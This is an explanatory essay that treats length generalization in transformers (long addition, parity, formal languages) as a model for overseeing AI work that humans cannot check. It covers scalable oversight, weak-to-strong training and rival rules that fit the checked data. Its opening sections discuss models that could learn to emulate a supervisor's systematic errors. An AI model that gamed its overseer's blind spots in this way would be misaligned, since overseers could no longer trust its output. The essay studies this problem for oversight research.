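# Extrapolation from small to large problem instances as a model of AI oversight beyond human checking

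## The question and the terms it needs

The examples people can supply to train a machine-learning model are often smaller or easier than the problems they want it to solve. For example, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to add numbers with up to 20 digits, then tested them on numbers with up to 100. Their best models got about 99% of the longer sums right.

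Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem. They can train a model on work that people can check, such as a short program or a summary of an article, but they will sometimes want it to do work that nobody can check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user meant, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. If training on 20-digit sums can produce correct 100-digit sums, perhaps training on checkable work can produce the intended behaviour on work that nobody can check. The question here is how much the arithmetic result and others like it support that hope.

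### Networks, tokens and seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct answer (the loss), shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or, in the addition experiments, a single digit. A mechanism called attention computes how much each token should draw on other tokens, and mixes in their information in that proportion. To add two numbers, the network has to combine digits from the same column, but attention alone carries little information about order. Most transformers therefore also have a positional scheme,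 a way of marking where each token is in the input.

The training distribution is the mix of problems from which the training examples come. McLeish and colleagues drew 20 million sums, with every combination of lengths up to 20 digits equally common. A fresh 15-digit sum is therefore "in distribution" and a 100-digit sum "out of distribution". They scored the models by exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every symbol is correct. This is a strict standard for long answers. A model that got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 37% of 100-digit answers fully correct. To get 99% of them fully correct, it would need to get roughly 9,999 digits in 10,000 right.

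Training runs can also learn different rules when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten runs on sums of up to 40 digits. After 10,000 training steps, all ten had a loss close to zero, but they behaved very differently on longer sums. McLeish and colleagues summarize the results in that work as ranging from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

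### Intended rules and their rivals

Instance size measures how large a problem is, such as the number of digits in a sum, nodes in a graph, or moves in a puzzle's solution. Length generalization means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Size generalization means the same for any measure of size, though researchers mostly use the term for graphs.

The intended rule is the input-output rule that the trainer wants the model to follow at every size. For addition it is f(a, b) = a + b. A rival rule agrees with the intended rule on every checked case and differs on some unchecked one. Rivals are easy to write down. Here is one that throws away everything to the left of the twentieth column before adding:

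g(a, b) = (a mod 10²⁰) + (b mod 10²⁰)

where "mod 10²⁰" keeps the last 20 digits of a number. On inputs of up to 20 digits f and g give identical answers, so no amount of testing in that range can separate them. On 100-digit numbers g is almost always wrong.

Other rival rules are harder to detect, such as one that adds correctly except that it loses any carry running through more than twelve columns in a row. A carry only passes through a column whose two digits add up to nine, and thirteen such columns in a row are so rare that random tests would almost never expose the fault, at 20 digits or at 100. High accuracy on large instances is therefore strong evidence that a model closely matches the intended rule on typical inputs, but weaker evidence that it has learned the rule itself.

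The checkable range is the set of instances where the overseer, meaning whoever trains or supervises the model, can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the addition experiment, the 20-digit limit stands in for the boundary of this range. Outside the laboratory, the boundary depends on the overseer's skill, time and tools, and it need not follow size or even difficulty. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as research on AI safety, and that people have got further with cryptography for accidental reasons, such as the amount of work that has gone into it.

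### Scalable oversight and three responses to it

Today's main methods for steering a model depend on people being able to check its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they rate highly. Where the raters cannot see a mistake, the method rewards whatever looks right. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving correct training signals or judgments on work that humans cannot reliably evaluate unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) aim for supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

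In January 2026 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that supervising models whose output people can't understand remained an unsolved problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgement is already systematically flawed on some of the tasks AI agents would have to do if they took over AI safety research, such as judging how much an experiment reveals about a model's honesty.

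Researchers have pursued three broad responses, and the labels they train on set them apart.

One approach is to give correct labels only on easy cases and rely on the model to generalize. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, call good results of this kind easy-to-hard generalization. They argue that measuring it helps to predict how models will carry over from settings where people can supervise them properly to settings where they can't. Harder problems are not necessarily larger, and Hase and colleagues sort questions by school grade, among other measures. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, describe the set-up in its simplest form, where only the easy problems come with solutions.

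Burns and colleagues coined the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a strong model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, outperforms that supervisor. The labels cover the hard cases themselves, but some are wrong.

- They fine-tune a small language model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) and let it label a fresh set of examples. Some of these labels are wrong.
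- They fine-tune a much larger model on the small model's labels.
- They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see the best it could do.

The small model stands in for human supervisors and the large one for a future system that surpasses them. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the large model trained on faulty labels scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

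The large model could learn to copy its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues hope it won't, because a strong model should already have a good internal grasp of the task, so the labels only need to draw it out. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% once they added a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions. It recovered little of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

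Later work has achieved a much higher PGR on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. When the team applied the best method to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced no statistically significant improvement. The team suspects that the simple scoring method they used in that trial was the reason, and they tried only one idea.

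Faulty labels and missing labels create different dangers. A supervisor who is right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones makes systematic errors, and Burns and colleagues note that a strong model can learn to emulate these. A wrong rule, "answer as the supervisor would", then fits the training data better than the intended rule does. If only the easy cases are labelled, and all of them correctly, the data contain no errors to copy, but any rule that agrees with the intended one on easy cases fits the data equally well, whatever answers it gives on hard cases.

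The remaining response is to improve the labels, so that people can check the hard cases too. In debate, a model argues for and against an answer while a human judges. Other methods give the human rater a model's critique of the work, or split a task into parts that people can check, as iterated amplification does. Bowman and colleagues test such methods by "sandwiching". They pick a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the answers at the end. The researchers' trial used existing answer keys instead of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

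These responses combine well in practice. For example, Ansh proposes showing raters a model's critiques before they judge, then training only on the judgments in which the raters felt confident. Many writers, including Ansh, use "scalable oversight" only for methods that strengthen the overseer, but *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out that broader definitions would include weak-to-strong generalization. The broad sense, in which scalable oversight is the problem and all three responses are attempts to solve it, makes comparison easier.

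### The inference in four premises

Experiments on instance size bear most directly on the response that uses correct labels on easy cases. Someone who takes them as evidence about oversight needs four premises:

1. *One rule is right at all sizes.* Column addition is correct for three digits and for three thousand. Likewise, whatever makes an answer about a short program honest, or a short program safe to run, also settles the matter for a million lines.
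2. *Small cases with correct labels single that rule out.* Every rival worth considering gives a wrong answer somewhere in the checked cases. The words "worth considering" matter, because the truncated sum g survives every check up to 20 digits. The premise has to be about some restricted class of rules, such as those with a short description.
3. *Training finds it.* The labels may point to one rule by some reasonable standard, and the training process must still arrive at that rule, whatever the seed.
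4. *The tasks studied resemble the tasks that need oversight.* Sums, mazes and graphs are enough like the work that people will be unable to check for behaviour on them to be informative about it.

From these it would follow that a model trained with correct labels inside the checkable range will behave as intended outside it.

The first premise is about the task, the second about the data and the third about the training process, so an experiment can support one without providing evidence about the others. Bowkis and colleagues divide a related inference differently, for the case where trainers use an easy task as a proxy for a different, hard one. Success on the proxy must reliably indicate success on the true task, and both this link and the performance itself must persist from training to real use.

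### Where the large answers come from

McLeish and colleagues could report 99% accuracy because any computer can add two 100-digit numbers exactly. Testing every combination of lengths up to 100 digits took more computing than anything else in the study, but it was not difficult in principle. The same is true of mazes, graphs and most puzzles, where an ordinary program can find the path or check the moves at sizes far beyond the training data. Researchers leave large instances out of training and use the known answers to score the model. Studies of weak-to-strong generalization also depend on having correct answers that are withheld from the model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they had correct labels for scientific purposes, and that nobody will have them for superhuman work that humans cannot evaluate. Wen and colleagues removed the labels from their agents' workspace and had a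 remote server score each submission against them.

An overseer beyond the checkable range has no such program. If one existed, it could supply the training labels, and the problem would be solved. Without it, the overseer can't score the final result or get the feedback that researchers use to find a design that works. McLeish and colleagues could compare several positional schemes by their accuracy on long sums. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times while refining them, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect. Someone who had the ten addition runs but no sums longer than 40 digits would see ten losses near zero and couldn't use them to tell a good run from a bad one.

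Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using such a method on tasks nobody can evaluate means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of doing so. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to avoid the leap. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict the result without measuring it. The other is to find a better way to evaluate the hard task itself, which would bring the overseer back to improving the labels.

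## Adding long numbers: positional schemes and digit order

Column addition repeats one small step. Each column takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, and all 200 occur in sums of two-digit numbers. A transformer trained on short sums has therefore had an example of every step in a long sum.

For years this didn't help much. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2021 study by Rodrigo Nogueira, Zhiying Jiang and Jimmy Lin among several that found longer sums difficult for transformers. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study in which Cem Anil and colleagues reported trouble with longer inputs even for LaMDA, a pretrained large language model. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, by Yongchao Zhou,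 Uri Alon and colleagues, compares the earlier results on addition. One model went from 10 digits to 11 and then faltered, and the best reached 1.5 times its training length.

### One sum in two digit orders

A language model writes its answer one symbol at a time, and in the normal order it writes the leftmost digit first. When it adds 653 and 49 (padded to 049) to get 702, the first digit is 7, which depends on every column to its right. The tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry only if the ones column produces one. With 46 in place of 49, the ones column produces no carry and the sum is 699. The model therefore has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything, and longer numbers can have longer chains.

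In reversed order the model writes 2, then 0, then 7, as a person would on paper:

- ones: 3 + 9 = 12, write 2 and carry 1
- tens: 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1
- hundreds: 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, write 7

No symbol records the carry, but the model can work it out from the symbols already there. Cho and colleagues show this for the 7 in the hundreds column. The tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 in that column, so a carry from the ones must have raised the total to 10, and the hundreds column gets a carry of 1. However long the numbers are, each new digit depends on at most five symbols, two in its own column and three in the column before.

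Zhou and colleagues got better results on long sums with reversed digits under every positional scheme they tried. The remaining errors were about as common with a carry as without one, so carries were no longer the main obstacle. The harder part was finding the right digits to add. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and tested on 11 often picked digits next to the correct ones. When the team wrote each pair of matching digits side by side, the mistake moved to neighbouring places in the answer. McLeish and colleagues likewise suspected that lining up the columns was harder for a transformer than doing the addition.

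### What the ordinary schemes provide

Learned absolute positions are the simplest scheme. The network stores one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the input and adds it to the vector for the token at that position. If the longest training input has 120 tokens, position 121 has an untrained vector or none at all. An older variant computes the vectors from sine and cosine functions, so it can produce one for any position, but training still doesn't cover positions past 120.

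Relative schemes use the distance between two tokens instead. T5, a language model from Google, looks up a number for each distance in a table and adds it to the attention score between the two tokens. All distances above a threshold share one entry. ALiBi subtracts r × distance from the score, where r is a fixed positive number, so attention favours recent tokens. Rotary encoding, which most leading open models used by 2024, rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position before attention compares them. The result then depends on how far apart the tokens are.

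Using distances doesn't remove the problem of unseen values. If both numbers have n digits, the two digits in any column are n + 1 places apart. A network trained on sums of up to 40 digits never has to match digits more than 41 places apart during training, but in a 100-digit sum it has to match digits 101 places apart.

Designers can also leave out positions entirely. In most language models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the fifth token has four predecessors and the tenth has nine. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a network's first layer can turn this difference into absolute positions, and that later layers can turn those into distances. But Cho and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer without positions gives the same first answer digit however the symbols in the question are reordered, as long as the last one stays in place. They calculate that such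 a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right, and 0.13% of five-digit sums.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared these options on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting. They trained models from scratch with three seeds, mostly on inputs of length up to 20, and tested them up to length 40. Nearly all the models were perfect or close to it up to length 20. Beyond that, models without positional encodings ranked first on average, followed by T5's scheme, then ALiBi, while rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.

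The ranking did not hold up in later work on addition. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with FIRE, a relative scheme that expresses a distance as a fraction. It computes

b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

where i and j are the places of the two tokens, f is a small learned network, and c and L are learned numbers. Since i − j is never larger than i, the fraction stays between 0 and 1 at any length, so f never receives a value outside that range. Without positions, the best of ten runs lost accuracy visibly beyond 60 digits, while the best FIRE run stayed near perfect to 100. Both had the help of reversed digits and index hints, which are described below.

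### Random positions

If unseen position numbers are the problem, a trainer can use large position numbers on short inputs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. They set a maximum position of 2,048, far above any length they will test. At each training step, they draw as many different numbers from that range as the input has tokens, then sort them. A five-token input might get positions 112, 480, 733, 1,406 and 1,990. The numbers preserve the order of the tokens, but their exact spacing carries no information. Over many steps, the network trains on the whole range.

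The experiments covered 15 tasks, with training on lengths up to 40 and testing on lengths 41 to 500. Random positions raised average accuracy by 12 percentage points, and on one task, finding a missing symbol in a duplicated string, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 100%. Binary addition improved much less, from 54.3% with the best ordinary scheme to 64.5% with the best random one, where guessing scores 50%. These figures come from the best of 30 runs for each scheme (ten seeds at three learning rates), so a typical run was probably worse. Covering the position numbers in training is evidently not enough for addition, because the network still has to identify which digits share a column.

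The method also needs a maximum length chosen in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, avoid this by drawing positions from a continuous range. In training they pick random points between 0 and 1 and sort them, and in testing they space the tokens evenly over the same range. With three seeds, their models copied strings twice as long as those in training with about 80% accuracy. A model without position encoding reached about 20% at one and a half times the training length. They also tested addition, but single out copying, reversing and sorting as the tasks with clear gains. Accuracy still fell as inputs got longer.

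### Marking the columns

The largest gains on addition came from schemes that mark which digits belong together. Index hints do this in the text itself by putting a letter before each digit. In normal order, the worked sum becomes

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2

The network can fill in the digit after c by finding the earlier c's and reading the digits that follow them. Zhou and colleagues took the hints for each sum as a consecutive run from an ordered list of 102 symbols, starting at a random point, so the models practiced with every symbol even on short sums. Models trained on numbers of 1 to 40 digits with hints, reversed digits, FIRE and random positions reached over 98% accuracy at 100 digits in the best of ten runs. Without hints, every positional scheme they tested failed on long sums, and some did badly even at 40 digits.

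Hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write them as well as the digits. The Abacus embeddings of McLeish and colleagues put the same information in the position numbers. Each number's count starts at its ones digit, and the symbols between numbers get 0. With all digits reversed, the worked sum is 356+94=207, with positions 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3. In training, every number in a sum starts its count from the same random value between 1 and 100. Training on 20-digit numbers therefore covers positions up to about 120, and the team says its models generalize to that same length, 120 digits. Standard transformers with this scheme averaged 92.9% on sums beyond the training lengths and up to 100 digits. The 99% figure came from a network that also applies the same layers more than once.

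Position coupling is a very similar idea, which Cho and colleagues developed independently. They pad the shorter number with zeros, keep the two inputs in normal order, reverse the answer and pad it to one extra digit. Then they give every digit in a column the same position number. If the random starting number is 6, the worked sum looks like this:

| Symbol | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
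|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The ones digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 have position 7, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 have position 6. To write the 7, the network needs the two input digits at position 6 for the sum and all three digits at position 7 for the carry.

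Cho and colleagues examined a small trained model with one layer and two attention heads (parts of the layer that each compute their own attention). They found that, roughly, one head drew on the two digits to be added and the other on the three that determine the carry. They also proved that, with suitable weights, a one-layer, two-head network whose vectors have d entries can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is 1,022 digits for d = 37. The proof doesn't show that training will find those weights.

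It mostly did in their experiments. After training on numbers of 1 to 30 digits, the median accuracy of eight runs was above 95% at 200 digits. The length of the training sums mattered a great deal, both for coupling and for index hints with FIRE. The table gives the length models reached. For coupling, this is the length at which the median run got more than 95% of answers right.

| Longest sums in training | Reach with index hints and FIRE | Reach with position coupling |
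|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

Cho and colleagues tested no further than 200 digits in this comparison, so the last two figures for coupling may be too low. Every row has the same rule and the same 200 column steps, but extending the correct labels by ten digits sometimes doubled how far the model extrapolated, and the results in the 10-digit row depend almost entirely on the positional scheme. An overseer therefore can't use the length of the checked examples alone to infer how far a model will extrapolate.

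Coupling also extends to harder arithmetic if the model writes out intermediate results. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained models to add up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. The model writes a running total after each number, so 57 + 48 + 96 gives 000, 750, 501, 102 with the digits reversed. Each digit gets two position numbers, one for its column and one for where its number comes in the list. With two layers and two heads, the median of six runs got at least 90% of answers right on problems with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. The largest problems need 1,023 correct symbols, so 90% accuracy corresponds to about one wrong symbol in 10,000 if errors are independent. A larger, six-layer network was less accurate in the worst cases, at 67.8%. Without the running totals, accuracy outside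 the training range was close to zero.

For multiplication, the team used three sets of position numbers and two stages of written steps. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55% over four seeds.

### Runs that agree on short sums and part on long ones

Most of these figures are medians, averages or best runs, and individual runs can vary very widely. Zhou and colleagues examined this variation in two experiments, both using their best recipe and training on sums of up to 40 digits. The first produced the ten runs that all reached a loss near zero but differed widely on longer sums. Those runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Every model answered sums within the training range perfectly.

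The second experiment crossed three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. With the same starting weights, changing the order alone could change the results a lot, though some starting weights gave good results under nearly any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run while accuracy on short sums stayed flat. The usual remedies did little to help. Larger models did not noticeably reduce the variation between runs. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, helped slightly at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, did serious harm at high levels.

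Two of the ten runs got almost no answers right at 100 digits. They had learned a rule that works up to 40 digits and breaks down completely on longer numbers. In the other eight runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and the mistakes followed no obvious pattern. These runs seem to have learned something close to column addition, with occasional slips.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated this kind of comparison with hundreds of seeds. They used reversed digits, index hints and rotary encoding, trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested at 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between. The split remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring didn't create it. Larger models were in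 the high-accuracy group more often. One-layer models never were, even though they were perfect on sums within the training range.

This is direct evidence about the third premise of the inference from small cases to large ones, that training finds the intended rule. With these recipes, whether training finds it depends on chance, and results on short sums do not show whether it did. Wider or deeper models make success more likely in Zhao's experiments, but those experiments go only five digits past the training range.

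Schemes that mark the columns in the position numbers look steadier. McLeish and colleagues describe their results as fairly consistent and report the mean of three runs. Three runs can't rule out rare failures, though. If one run in ten failed, all three would still succeed 73% of the time (0.9³). Cho and colleagues report the median of eight runs, which can stay high even when a few runs fail.

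### A rival rule inside two-digit addition

Researchers can use small models to see what a network has learned instead of addition. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and tested them on three-digit sums. The training data covered the whole checkable range and included all 200 column steps.

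The first failure came from a change in format, with no increase in the size of the numbers. With learned absolute positions, the model got 92% of two-digit sums right in the format used for training, such as 49+07=056. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Simplified versions of position coupling and other structured schemes got more individual symbols right but almost no complete answers. Training on sums in the new format as well raised accuracy on that format to 44%. In the work on coupling, models trained on sums of many different lengths, so the result doesn't contradict that work, but it suggests that coupling needs such variety to work.

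Even with the format problem reduced, models still failed on genuine three-digit sums because they followed a different rule that also fit the training data. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. Writing the carry as the hundreds digit is therefore correct on every training example, but for 241 + 320 it gives 0 instead of 5. Shintani found that models strongly favored the digit given by this rule over the correct one. More training on duplicates of the old data did not remove this preference, but training on examples chosen to contradict the rule reversed it.

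Accuracy on three-digit sums was still below 5%, because the models tended to get the upper digits right but attach the wrong lower ones. Training that taught the lower digits together with correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on the type of carry, and to 72–75% in a slightly larger model. Most of the remaining mistakes were in the tens digit. A final correction for these mistakes raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%, averaged over ten seeds.

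A test inside the two-digit range wouldn't have exposed these faults. Shintani hid a random fifth of the two-digit sums and found that a simple program could answer all of them by looking up column steps in the other four fifths. The same program scored zero when the hidden sums were those with sustained carries. A random test set mostly covers steps that are already in the training set.

### Observed steps and a different layout

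All the models discussed so far learned from text, mostly from questions with final answers. Two recent studies give the learner much more of the procedure. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion train a small network to imitate a program that adds numbers on a grid. At each step, the training data record the symbol the program reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. They don't record the program's internal state, such as whether it is carrying a 1, so the network has to infer that state from the sequence of steps.

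A network trained on 225 examples of decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, made no errors in tests up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. Decimal multiplication needed 10,000 examples with numbers of up to five digits and worked up to 180 digits.

These are much longer extrapolations than any transformer had achieved on addition, but the network had more help. Papazov and colleagues gave it exactly as many internal dimensions as the teaching program has states, which is 20 for decimal addition. The tests were also small. To count a length as solved, the team required correct answers on 10 random pairs and on all 100 pairs of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 777 + 444. Such pairs had turned out to be the hardest cases, and the training set included all of them at three digits. The team cautions that tests can raise confidence in the network but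 cannot establish that it has learned the exact rule, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs of this kind always behave alike.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that a digit of a product can be far from the input digits it depends on because the numbers are written in a line. Researchers often blame this long-range dependency for the difficulty of multiplication, but on a two-dimensional grid, every step needs only neighbouring cells.

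Each cell of the grid starts with the product of one binary digit from each number. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. Values with the same place value then move diagonally into the same column, giving totals of 1, 2 and 1. Carrying turns the 2 into 0 and adds 1 to the next column, which then also totals 2. Carrying again gives 1001, or 9.

Wei trained a network with 321 adjustable values to perform one step of this process on numbers of 2 to 6 bits (binary digits), then applied it repeatedly. The network was 100% correct at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Training converged with all ten seeds. Five other networks, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but all failed on larger numbers when Wei applied it repeatedly.

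The experiment supports the claim that the distance between related digits depends on the layout. It provides less evidence about whether multiplication is easy to learn from examples, because Wei's program computes the partial products before the network starts, and the training labels give the correct next state of the grid at each step. The network has to learn one local rule whose form Wei knew beforehand. The other networks' failures show that a network can be perfectly accurate on a single step and still fail the task completely.

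### What the designers supplied

Each successful method builds in much of the addition procedure taught in school. Reversing the digits sets where the calculation starts. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and coupling mark the columns, and running totals break a long problem into steps. Cho and colleagues say they aim to instil the known structure of a task in the model.

That structure helps with the kind of growth it was designed for. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 69% and FIRE 55%. Counting digits from the start of each number doesn't help with a longer list, and when the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus scored 10% and FIRE 21%.

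The designers also used the answers to long sums to choose which recipes and models to keep. Zhou and colleagues compared recipes largely by their best run out of ten on sums of up to 100 digits. In their experiments on training length, Cho and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and picked the one with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. None of those sums was in the training set, but they influenced which model the team reported.

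Choosing the position numbers requires a different kind of knowledge. For addition, anyone who knows the method can see which digits belong in the same column. Cho and colleagues leave tasks with hidden or unknown structure to future work, and in their second paper they say that even for known structures, their choices relied heavily on intuition.

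## Parity, counting and formal languages: how long must the checked examples be?

On some tasks simpler than addition, transformers extrapolate to longer inputs without a special format or positional scheme. Researchers often study such tasks as formal languages, which are sets of strings, and the model must decide whether a given string belongs to the set. Majority is the set of strings with more a's than b's, and parity is the set of strings with an even number of a's. Both rules are short and hold at every length, but transformers trained on short strings usually succeed on longer ones for majority and fail for parity.

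### Seven tasks and a conjecture

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary transformers from scratch on seven tasks, using learned absolute position embeddings. (Yongchao Zhou led the addition study.) They placed the training examples at random points in the input window so that training covered every position.

In one counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and writes 2 3 4 5. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. In another task, models had to name the most frequent symbol in a string, with 52 possible symbols. After training on strings of at most 10 symbols, they still reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60. Models trained to sort could also sort lists longer than those in training. On parity, accuracy was no better than chance once the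 strings were five symbols longer than the training limit.

Whether models could copy longer strings than they were trained on depended on whether symbols repeated. When no symbol occurred twice, models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two different symbols, the models failed on longer strings. The intended rule is the same in both cases, but without repeats a model can follow it easily by finding the symbol it just wrote in the original string and writing the one after it. In a string like abaab, an a can come before either letter, so the model has to keep track of its exact place.

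Parity is hard for a different reason. The natural method is to read the string one symbol at a time, switching between "even" and "odd" at each a. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take an extra step for every extra symbol before it answers. It could add up all the a's at once and check whether the total is even, but the total must be exact, however large. The difficulty largely disappears if the model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Zhou and colleagues had their models write the running parity each time it changed, with index hints to help them keep their place. Once the training strings were longer than about 35 symbols, most runs were perfect at length 50.

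To explain these differences, the team used RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. Its operations mirror those of a transformer, and it has no loops. Zhou and colleagues restricted it further and called the result RASP-L. In RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move one place forward or back, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one. Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to length-generalize on a task under three conditions:

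- One transformer, with one setting of its weights, can compute the rule at every length.
- The rule has a simple program in RASP-L.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the rule on the training distribution and departs from it elsewhere.

The last condition is a version of the premise that small cases single out the intended rule. It also narrows the rivals worth considering to those with shorter RASP-L programs. The counting task shows why diversity matters. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models didn't extrapolate at all. A program that stops after a fixed number of symbols would have fitted those data as well as the intended rule.

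The conjecture matched all seven tasks. The team could write short programs for the four tasks where models extrapolated but not for the three where they failed, although failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes that having a short program makes a task easy to learn, arguing that a large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically. Which tasks are hard also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better extrapolation on parity, copying and addition from networks that repeat their layers more often on longer inputs.

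### Programs that count

Zhou and colleagues never fully formalized RASP-L, so nobody could prove that a task lay outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP instead, a language that Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced the same year. At each place in the string, a C-RASP program can count how many places so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and use the results as conditions for further counts. Majority needs one comparison:

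#[a] > #[b]

where #[a] is the number of a's so far. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity. Roughly speaking, a program has a fixed number of comparisons, while the answer to parity changes with every additional a.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner that produces a series of transformers, one for each input limit n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it does the following:

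- It considers the transformers that can read up to n symbols, and keeps those that match the intended rule on every string of up to n/2 symbols.
- It gives each of these a complexity score, which adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone.
- It picks one whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

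If a C-RASP program computes the rule, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, even though it only had to match strings of up to n/2. In the proof, the score keeps the number of distinct algorithms finite, and every wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string. The learner discards a wrong algorithm once n/2 reaches the length of that string, so eventually only correct ones are left.

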